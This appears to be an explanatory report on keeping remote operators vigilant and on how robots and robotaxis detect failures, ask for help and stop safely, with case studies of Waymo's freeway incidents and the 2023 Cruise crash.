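In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more of the blips on their screens as a flight went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report whenever the hand, which normally moved in single steps, made a double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on tank crews and similar teams, accuracy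 fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. Across many later experiments, it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues from studies of workload, brain activity and stress that watching for rare events is demanding. Researchers had long assumed that it was restful and that understimulated people became drowsy. On the paper's account, the watcher has to keep checking for something that hardly ever comes, and this uses up mental resources. People doing such tasks become less engaged and more distressed, especially when the task is difficult.

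A company choosing a remedy needs to know the cause, because a bored operator needs more to do and an exhausted one needs rest. Researchers have not settled which explanation is right, and Helton and Russell (2015) describe attempts to combine the two. Peter Hancock, a human-factors researcher, blames the dull displays typical of laboratories, which leave people bored and without a sense of control. Wohleber (2019) contrasts this with Warm's view that automation turns operators into monitors however good the display is.

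*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment closer to an operator's real job. People supervised simulated drones for four hours, with input needed only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to MIT News, each person monitored four drones and chose areas for them to search. Participants were distracted for almost half the time and became less able to stay focused as the session went on.

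Distraction did not always hurt participants' results. The second-best participant was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1% below the best, because he kept switching his attention back to the screen. This works when a problem lasts until the next glance. An operator who looks at the screen for 10 seconds in every 30 will notice a robot lying on the floor, but has only about a 37% chance of seeing any part of a one-second slip.

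The double step in Mackworth's test was also brief. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University, cites a 1971 conclusion by the psychologist Donald Broadbent that detection does not decline when signals stay visible. A stopped robot stays visible, so it is easier to supervise than one whose grip might fail for a moment.

### Rare faults and reliable robots

People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. In a 1969 experiment that the Dalhousie review describes, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people rows of disks and asked them to report any row with one slightly larger disk. The share of rows with a larger disk varied from 2% to 36%. When such rows were more common, people found a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms.

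Signal detection theory explains why. A watcher who wants to keep the average cost of mistakes low should report a fault only when

*strength of evidence > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed fault)*

Here *p* is the chance of a fault before looking, and the strength of evidence is how many times more likely the picture is with a fault than without one. If a missed fault and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 9 when one picture in 10 shows a fault and 999 when one in 1,000 does. A watcher who learns that faults are rare will therefore let doubtful cases pass, even with good eyesight.

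Researchers disagree about whether people also get worse at telling a fault from a normal picture. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found this loss across a wide range of tasks. The Dalhousie review questions how much of the decline it explains, partly because some watchers may have stopped looking. People also detect faults less well when they have to check more harmless events per minute, so a person watching six busy robots for one rare fault faces both problems.

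Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its reliability justifies. It can develop from sensible learning. A simple statistical rule estimates the chance that the next attempt will fail after *n* successes in a row as 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), which is about 2% after 50 successes and 0.2% after 500. That estimate is reasonable for the same robot doing the same job in the same kitchen. A software update or a new home can suddenly make it wrong, but the operator may keep relying on the old record. Even a person in the vehicle can stop watching, as the safety driver did before Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

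A small experiment shows that people can pay less attention as a task becomes familiar. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine students supervise four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions. The students paid less attention in the second session, and several said they no longer needed to watch as much to feel that the mission was going well. Their scores did not differ significantly between sessions, so this was not necessarily overtrust. To show overtrust, an experiment would have to make the vehicles less reliable without warning and measure how long people took to notice.

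### Skill after months without practice

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots fly often, but mostly with automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator with different systems switched off. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows how to steer) turned off, yet the group's hand flying was mostly intact.

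The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight computer and recognising failed instruments without automatic warnings. They missed five of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, and those five errors averaged 4,686 feet. Casner told Inside Science that pilots flying without automation have to hold a picture of the flight in their heads and "build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

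Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying fully by hand. Mind-wandering during automated flight was associated with performance on the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep the skills these tasks require if they actively follow what the automation is doing. The study cannot prove this because it had no scores from before the pilots began relying on automation.

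Sharing control also caused errors. When pilots abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments if they steered by hand while the computer managed the engines, but only two if they controlled both. A person who moves a humanoid's arms while its software keeps it upright shares control in a similar way, and would need to practise that combination.

Experienced workers may lose skill within months. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients during the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% during the three months after. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop, because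 the researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use the AI. The finding is still relevant to remote operators, because much of their job is also noticing things.

As robots improve, operators can lose practice at taking control even if they stay busy. Suppose 100 operators share 1,000 direct takeovers a month, or ten each. If improvements cut the total to 20, each operator takes control once every five months on average, a longer gap than the one in the 1971 study. They may still answer hundreds of easier requests in between. Operators may get to practice a rarely needed control, such as Waymo's for creeping a car onto the shoulder, only in drills.

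### Operators who answer a queue

Operators who answer requests, as Tesla's and Waymo's do, largely avoid the vigilance decrement, because a request can stay on the screen until someone answers it. The remaining risk is that operators answer without looking carefully.

If 49 of every 50 plans sent to an operator for approval are sound, an operator who approves them all is right 98% of the time and works faster than a careful colleague. Waymo measures its remote agents' correctness and handling time, and Motional's measures include the time needed to resolve a request. Unless a company separately checks decisions on unsound plans, an operator who approves everything could look like one of its best. People who approve requests from software agents can also fall into the habit of approving everything.

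Operators who work from a queue also have to switch scenes quickly. A Waymo agent's next request may come from another city, and the agent has to understand the new scene from scratch. Judging a path through a crash scene takes much more understanding of the street than checking whether a cabin is clean. An operator who has just handled a run of simple requests may give a difficult one too little time.

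The mix of requests changes as software improves. Motional's agents once got plenty of practice with unusual static obstacles, which now make up only a small share of their work. If the other requests cover many kinds of problem, agents get less practice with each one. Motional doesn't say how varied those requests are, so its agents may now be getting regular practice with a different set of problems.

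### Shift rules

Four of the seven companies gave Markey some details of their operators' hours.

| Company | Shift | Breaks and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks away from the desk, three or four days off a week |
| May Mobility | 7 hours 45 minutes | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Tesla | Typically 7.5 hours of seated work | Two 15-minute breaks, a 30-minute lunch, at most five days in a row |
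| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including night shifts | Agents can log out for a break when tired |

These rules deal mainly with tiredness. They would do little about the vigilance decrement in someone who has to watch continuously, since even May's 75 minutes is more than twice as long as the decline usually takes.

Aurora's 12-hour shifts are three times as long as the sessions in the drone experiments. Its trucks run day and night, and Interiano describes fatigue training, time off for tired staff and protection from retaliation for anyone who reports fatigue. A 12-hour night is hard whether requests are rare or constant, though for different reasons, and Aurora did not say how much of a shift its specialists spend handling them.

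May asks its agents before each shift whether they are well rested, and managers also assess them. Adding a short reaction test would help, because tired people can misjudge their own condition. In one such test, the psychomotor vigilance task, a person responds as quickly as possible each time a timer appears. The Dalhousie review reports that even a three-minute version can detect the effects of sleep loss.

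### Breaks, planted faults and drills

Laboratory experiments provide good support for frequent breaks. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A company could rotate its operators every half-hour between watching robots and other work, such as reviewing recordings. It would need more staff to do this, and someone would have to cover each short break.

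Regular reminders look less promising. Mkrtchyan and colleagues played chimes to their nine students in one of two sessions and found no overall benefit. Some students were already concentrating and did not understand why the system was prompting them, though the chimes may have helped the most distracted student. But the group was distracted only 12% of the time, compared with 44% in an earlier study, so the experiment was a poor test of reminders for bored operators.

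A planted fault is a test case that a company slips into an operator's normal work. Airport security does this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. The method should help because people detect a larger share of signals when signals are common, and because Mackworth found that feedback on performance reduced the decline in detection over time. If one plan in 1,000 is unsound, adding 20 unsound test plans to every 1,000 raises the share to about 2%. The company would also quickly discover if an operator was approving everything. The drawback is more false alarms, which cause robots to stop unnecessarily. Operators may also learn to recognise the tests, and the company must make sure that no answer to a test reaches a real robot.

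This evidence is indirect because it comes from people watching for signals in a laboratory, not people running robots. A finding that supports drills is indirect for the same reason. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who trained with frequent signals later detected more of them, even when signals became rare. A simulator can provide this kind of training by presenting a year's worth of unusual failures in an afternoon.

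Companies already use simulators. Waymo trains agents with recordings of real events and recertifies them every six months, while May turns poorly handled sessions into simulations. The pilot studies suggest spending much of the training time on working out what has gone wrong, since that skill fades faster than manual control. Six months may be too long between drills, because pilots had lost mental skills after four months. Drills also cannot cover faults nobody has foreseen, as Bainbridge pointed out.

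A company could find out how often operators need breaks and drills by planting test faults at random points in their shifts. For each test, it would record how long the operator had been working and how long ago they last handled a similar case. It should count missed faults, false alarms and wrong first moves separately. If operators miss more faults after 30 minutes, they need more frequent breaks. If they make more wrong first moves after two months without practice, recertifying them every six months is not enough.

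## Whether a robot knows when to ask for help

Operators who work from a queue see only the cases that robots send them. Even a rested, well-trained operator cannot help with a failure the robot's software did not detect, such as a hob left on.

### Missed failures and needless calls

The software can miss a failure, or it can call someone when nothing is wrong. Suppose a robot does 1,000 tasks and fails at 2% of them. Its detector catches 90% of the failures but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the successful tasks. It then calls an operator for 18 of the 20 failures and misses the other two, and it makes 49 needless calls during the 980 successful tasks. Operators get 67 calls, and only 27% of them involve a real failure.

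That share is low because failures are rare. The table applies the same detector to a worse robot and a better one.

| Failures per 1,000 tasks | Failures caught | Silent failures | Needless calls | Share of calls that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 396 | 44 | 28 | 93% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 50 | 3% |

The first row uses the failure rate from Figure's home trials. Nearly every call from such a robot reports a real failure. As the robot improves, silent failures become rarer, but most calls become false alarms. Operators who seldom see a real failure may dismiss some that the detector catches. False alarms also take up time that operators could spend on other robots. The detector may not keep catching 90% of failures, because engineers will tend to fix the ones they can detect, and the rest may be harder to spot.

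Engineers can make a detector more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms. If this one caught 99% of failures but raised false alarms in 20% of good tasks, silent failures would fall from two to 0.2 per 1,000 tasks, and needless calls would rise from 49 to 196. The change might be worthwhile for a robot carrying hot water, but probably not for one folding shirts.

### KnowNo and conformal prediction

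*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an influential system for deciding when a robot should ask for help. KnowNo is for robots that use a large language model to plan their next step. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one.

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
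2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so these numbers can't be taken at face value.
3. Beforehand, the researchers collect 400 example situations and mark the right option in each. They score each example as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means the model did badly.
4. They sort the scores and choose a cut-off. For a success target of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st lowest of the 400.
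5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus the cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. With an invented cut-off of 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both options remain and the robot asks for help. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead with it.

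The guarantee is

*P(the right option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε*

where *ε* is the failure rate the user accepts, here 0.15. It follows from a simple ranking argument. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It will therefore be no higher than the cut-off at least 85% of the time. This works even if the model's confidence is poor, because a poor model leaves more options in the set and so asks more often. (Ren and colleagues tighten the cut-off slightly so that they can reuse one set of examples.)

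The argument fails when conditions change after calibration. If a robot is calibrated in an office kitchen and then moved to a home with unfamiliar dishes, its new scores may no longer be spread evenly among the calibration scores. The robot could then be confidently wrong more than 15% of the time, and the method would not reveal this. The guarantee of task success also assumes that the person always answers correctly, but the Waymo agent in the school bus case answered incorrectly.

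Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a wheeled robot with an arm in an office kitchen, using deliberately ambiguous instructions. The robot asked for help in 67% of cases and chose a correct plan in 87%, compared with 62% when it never asked. But it completed only 76% of the tasks. In 11% of cases, the plan was correct but the robot still failed, for reasons KnowNo was not designed to detect, such as a bad grasp.

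### Detectors that follow the movement

Many generalist robots use learned policies that produce movements directly rather than choosing from a list of options. Newer detectors therefore repeatedly calculate a failure score while the robot works and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, combined two such detectors in a system called Sentinel. The first looks for erratic behaviour. The policy plans a short series of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive plans overlap. If one plan goes left round a chair and the next goes right, the detector adds the disagreement to a running total. The second detector is a vision-language model that uses video to check whether the robot is making progress, because a robot can consistently do the wrong thing. The model took 14 seconds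 on average to reply, which is acceptable if the robot has stalled but too slow if a pan is slipping.

On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failed runs and raised one false alarm in ten successful ones. The first detector alone caught eight failures, and the second alone caught nine. Ten failures are too few to show that a detector is reliable, because a detector that misses a quarter of failures would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. The alarm came 9.6 seconds into the run on average, but Agia and colleagues designed Sentinel to detect failures as they happen rather than predict them.

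Their simulations also show why a robot should not ask for help whenever a scene looks unfamiliar. When the researchers changed the size of a box that two robots had to close, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors, which measured only how unusual the images were, flagged every one of those successes as a failure.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem on real robots. They built a failure detector, FAIL-Detect, at the Toyota Research Institute and trained it only on successful runs, because failures are too varied to collect in full. On a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was about 74%. This figure uses the best scoring method for each setting, so a company that had to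 choose one method in advance would probably do worse. If the detector caught 74% of failures and falsely flagged 26% of successes, the robot with 20 failures per 1,000 tasks would make about 255 needless calls for help and fail about five times without calling.

The researchers then gave the robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula next to it, or a green towel when it had trained only with white and grey ones. Most of the scoring methods did worse with thresholds set under familiar conditions, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Conformal prediction guarantees that false alarms stay below a chosen level only if conditions stay the same. Setting a new threshold from successful runs in the new conditions can help, but for a home robot, a company would have to collect those runs in each customer's home.

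*SAFE* (2025) tests whether one failure detector can work on tasks it has not seen. The detector is a small neural network trained on successful and failed runs. It uses the internal signals of the robot's policy, which look similar across tasks when the policy is failing. In simulation, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78% of the time on new tasks, compared with 81% on familiar ones (guessing would give 50%). The tests on a real arm covered 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each.

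In simulation, *SAFE* could often raise an alarm early in a run, potentially before a person judged that the robot had failed. In one example on the real arm, however, the alarm came after an object had slipped out of the gripper. An operator alerted that late could still pick up a dropped toy, but could not prevent a pan of hot water from spilling.

### Guarantees on unfamiliar tasks

Detectors have improved since then, but their results still depend heavily on the task and the policy. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) combined a check for unfamiliar internal signals with a check for inconsistent plans, and tested the method on six real tasks. Their score, which has a maximum of 1, rises when a detector catches more failures and when more of its alarms are real. On a task with cups, the method scored 0.93 with one robot policy and 0.63 with another. The two scores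 are not strictly comparable, because the score also tends to be higher for a policy that fails more often. Still, a maker that replaces a robot's policy can't assume that the detector will keep working.

Engineers set the threshold for most of these detectors from successful runs, so the statistical guarantee limits how often a detector flags a success but not how often it misses a failure. Even a detector that never raised an alarm would meet it. *SAFECAST* (2026), which studies detection under changed conditions, and *FailureSpot* (2026), which tries to locate the moment a failure begins, both set their thresholds this way.

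Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, address this gap. In November they presented VLA-TuG, a small network that reads a policy's internal signals and learns mainly from the period before a failure. They set its threshold from both successful and failed runs, so that

*P(false alarm rate ≤ α and early detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ*

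The user chooses the highest acceptable false alarm rate *α* and the lowest acceptable detection rate *β*. *δ* is the chance that unrepresentative calibration runs produced a bad threshold. Someone has to collect failed runs and mark when each failure began, which is reasonable when the robot drops cups but not when it injures people.

The researchers used 228 simulated tasks and eight real ones. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every test for which the method could certify a threshold. On new tasks, the false alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of such tests, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods. (The paper's abstract gives the 86% for both limits, but its detailed results give it only for false alarms.) That is a large improvement, but the limit still failed in at least one test in seven, which makes it a weak guarantee for a robot that meets new tasks every day.

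The standard for "early" is also generous, since VLA-TuG gets credit for any alarm that comes at or before the moment the robot makes an obvious mistake or gets stuck. An on-call operator who needs ten seconds to understand the scene would need the alarm at least ten seconds before that moment. A last-moment alarm is more useful to software on the robot, which can stop the arm or change the grip. VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp or a misplaced object, which could save a newly connected operator some time.

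The missing measurement for home robots is the share of tasks that failed without a call for help. A company could estimate it by having people review a random sample of recordings in which the robot did not call. The sample would have to be large, because in the example with 20 failures per 1,000 tasks, only two of the 933 tasks without a call had failed. Finding no failures in 3,000 reviewed tasks would show only that the silent failure rate was probably below 0.1%. Reviewers should also record how many seconds before the harm each call came, because a detection rate does not show whether an operator had time to act.

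### Waymo in construction zones

One night in April 2024, well before Waymo carried passengers on freeways, one of its cars was returning to its San Francisco depot when it reached a closed road near a freeway. It pulled over in an area blocked off by cones, and other vehicles followed it. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reported that six Waymos got stuck. The first could not turn back because its only other route was the freeway, where the company still required a human driver. Roadside staff cleared the cars within 30 minutes, and Waymo rerouted its other cars.

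Waymo began freeway rides in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Seven such incidents happened in the Bay Area on May 18 alone. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, said his car went through the cones on Highway 101 and sped up, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*. A highway patrol car chased the Waymo, and officers shouted for it to stop, until it left the freeway and drove into a residential area.

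Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Its recall report described more than a dozen incursions, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Waymo resumed freeway driving in July after a software update.

On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions there. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and officers had to block it with their vehicles. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on any freeway in the state. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May 18 incidents. The order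 became public on November 17, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company issued another recall on November 20, covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic.

It is not publicly known whether any of these cars asked for help. CBS News, KQED and Potter do not report a request for help, or a reply from a remote agent, in any of the incidents. The highway patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the car on Interstate 280, but the car may still have communicated with Waymo's staff.

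The June recall filing gives a partial explanation. As quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), it attributes the problem to cars "failing to recognize the construction zone", wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that did not recognise the zone had no reason to ask about it, which would be a silent failure of the kind Koopman describes. A car that put another hazard first may have registered the cones and driven in anyway. Even if it had asked for help, it would have covered about 270 metres at 60 mph if an agent took ten seconds to look and reply.

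Three cars were in the same closure, which also suggests that their shared software repeated a mistake. If the first car had requested help, an agent could have warned the other two, much as Waymo rerouted its other cars in 2024.

Waymo could make its cars ask for help more readily when they see cones, but it provides over half a million trips a week, so a needless request on 1% of them would add more than 5,000 requests a week. Nearly all of these extra requests would concern roads that were safe to use, because the incursions were rare compared with the number of trips. A shared cause such as a blackout can also lead many cars to request confirmation at once.

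The DMV will keep the ban until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. For each incursion, Waymo's logs could show when the software first classified the lane as closed, whether the car requested help, and what answer it received. If the software never detected the closure, Waymo needs to improve the car's perception. If the software detected it but the car drove in without requesting help, Waymo needs to change the rules for requesting help or stopping. If the car requested help and got a wrong or late answer, that would suggest a problem with remote assistance.

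## Whether a robot can wait safely for help

Even a robot that asks for help in time has to wait for the answer, so remote advice is safe only if nothing gets worse during the wait.

### Where a car stops

The driving-automation standard SAE J3016 defines the minimal-risk condition, the state in which a car waits. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) restates it as a condition that a person or the automated system brings a vehicle to in order to reduce crash risk when a trip "cannot or should not be completed". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), describes it as basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped.

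Despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" only has to be a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. A vehicle can meet the definition even if there was a much safer place to stop fifty metres further on.

How a vehicle should stop depends on the road and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a glossary entry from the British standards body, gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault may pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) may have to stop at once. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. Under a United Nations proposal, summarised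 in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, but the proposal does not specify how it gets there.

Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, included its own five-step scale in a filing to a California regulator.

| Step | State of the car | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Finishes its shift |
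| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under tighter limits, then returns to the depot |
| 3 | Fault that puts its driving at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system, steering clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

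A car can therefore reach the best stopping places only if it still works fairly well. With a small fault it can look for a quiet kerb, but if it has lost its main driving system it has to stop where it is.

A car that stops in its lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it. Exponent, an engineering firm whose analysis Cruise attached to the same filing, estimates that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. With hard braking after that, a driver needs roughly 105 to 130 metres to stop from 60 mph, and 30 to 40 metres from 25 mph. A robotaxi that stops in a city lane will mostly cause a queue, but one that stops just beyond a bend on a freeway could cause a fatal crash. Even a slow street is a bad place to stop if an ambulance needs to get through or a railway crosses it.

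### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

Choosing a stop is especially hard just after a collision. The best-documented case is a crash in San Francisco involving a Cruise robotaxi. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise had told regulators, and Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise released both reports in January 2024, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Koopman built a timeline from the reports and advises readers to assume they show Cruise in the best possible light.

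At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman ahead of them was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
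|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is about 6.5 m short of the point of impact |
| 0.25 s before | The car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s after | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s after | The car stops |
| 1.83 s after | The car moves off again to pull over |
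| 5.8 s after | The software registers a mismatch in wheel speeds and starts to stop the car |
| 8.8 s after | The car comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, because avoiding her would have required braking the moment she landed. Koopman replies that the software had earlier warnings, because it was tracking a person caught in traffic one lane away. They disagree less about what happened after the impact. Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed it and would have investigated before driving on.

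The software detected the collision but misjudged where on the car it occurred. It inferred the point of impact from object tracking just beforehand, when the relevant lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise's rules for a side impact called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop on the spot. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map showed the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software rejected the position and drove on.

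The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. It stopped the car because one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which it treated as a fault. Otherwise, the car could have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

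By Koopman's timeline, Cruise's remote assistance staff, who were contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again. With a stop button and a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, the shortest average in the takeover studies, staff who connected at five seconds would have sent a stop command a tenth of a second before the software began to stop the car. They could have prevented the dragging only if the car had waited for them before moving.

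Only second-hand notes record what the remote staff saw. A Cruise employee interviewed them about a week later and wrote that one had seen the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two workers only after Cruise had cut its workforce. One declined an interview and the other did not respond.

The remote link was more useful afterwards. Emergency crews arrived at 9:37 p.m. and used it to ask the staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman. But a bystander had called 911, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did. Cruise first rated the crash as minor. Most of the company learned of the dragging only after 3:45 a.m., when a director worked it out from the remote centre's data. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of failing to disclose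 what the car had done after the impact.

### When the safe manoeuvre uses the same sensors

Cruise designed the pull-over as a safety measure, but it caused harm because it relied on the same object tracking that had just lost the woman. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash, so the five-step scale did not take effect until the wheel speeds diverged. A scale like this helps when a part breaks and the software detects it, but not when the software misinterprets the street without detecting the error.

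The wheel sensors helped because they did not depend on the cameras or lidar. Engineers could use such signals more deliberately, keeping the car still after a jolt or wheel slip whatever the cameras show. Koopman argues that after a collision the car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone under the car. He thinks a short wait for remote assistance justifies blocking a lane, and suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxi jams may have pushed Cruise towards clearing the road quickly.

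On a street with a 25 mph limit, Koopman's rule would have delayed traffic for a few minutes. On a freeway the choice is harder, because another vehicle may hit the car while it waits. Still, a remote operator is well suited to checking whether anyone is under the car. The car has stopped, so the operator has time to look, and in this case the software had just got the answer wrong. The operator would need a camera view of the ground beside the wheels, which this car had.

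### Three ways to stop a machine

A humanoid is harder to stop safely than a car. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on.

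| | Fixed factory arm | Humanoid on wheels | Humanoid on legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Brakes clamp the joints | Usually stays upright, but its arms may drop | Falls |
| Category 1 | Halts, then the brakes hold it | Halts and can lower its arms first | Falls when the power goes, unless it has already sat or lain down |
| Category 2 | Holds its position | Holds its position | Stands for as long as its balance software works |

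Under the same standard, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the robot unpowered. A legged humanoid will therefore fall unless it gets down before losing power. That might take two or three seconds, which is too long if an arm is pressing on someone. A designer could make the arms halt or go soft immediately while the legs keep power until the robot is down.

Locking the leg joints is not enough. A humanoid with locked joints is like a statue, which stays up only while its centre of mass is above its feet. If the centre of mass is 0.9 m up and 12 cm behind the toes, the robot tips forward once it leans more than

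*arctan(0.12 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 7.6 degrees*

A shove that sets a standing robot moving at about 0.4 m/s would be enough to topple it. If the robot kneels, with its centre of mass at 0.5 m and 25 cm of support in front, it can tilt further before toppling, to about 27 degrees, and the shove needed rises to 1.1 m/s. Kneeling is a much better way to wait, but the robot needs power to kneel. In mid-stride its centre of mass may already be beyond its standing foot, and locking the joints would then make it fall.

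A load makes standing less stable. A 3 kg pan held half a metre in front of a 30 kg robot moves the combined centre of mass forward by about 4.5 cm. A tilt of less than 5 degrees is then enough to tip the standing robot over.

### Full hands

A robot with an empty hand can usually just stop, but when it is holding something, no pose is safe by default. The safe state depends on the object and on how far the robot has got with the task. If the robot is passing a cup to a small child, it may spill the drink by letting go, pulling back or going rigid, depending on whether the child has hold of the cup. A pan of hot water is dangerous in nearly every position except on a flat surface.

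Before each step, software could check that the robot would have a safe way to stop and wait for help. Before lifting a pan off the hob, for example, the robot would check that it could put the pan back. Before carrying the pan across the kitchen, it would find places to set it down along the way. If there were none, it would leave the pan where it was.

The weakness is the same as in the Cruise crash. A robot that loses its grip because it has misjudged a distance may also misjudge the distance to the worktop. A force sensor in the wrist can provide a separate check. The load on the wrist drops by the pan's weight once the worktop is carrying the pan, and the software can keep the fingers closed until the load drops.

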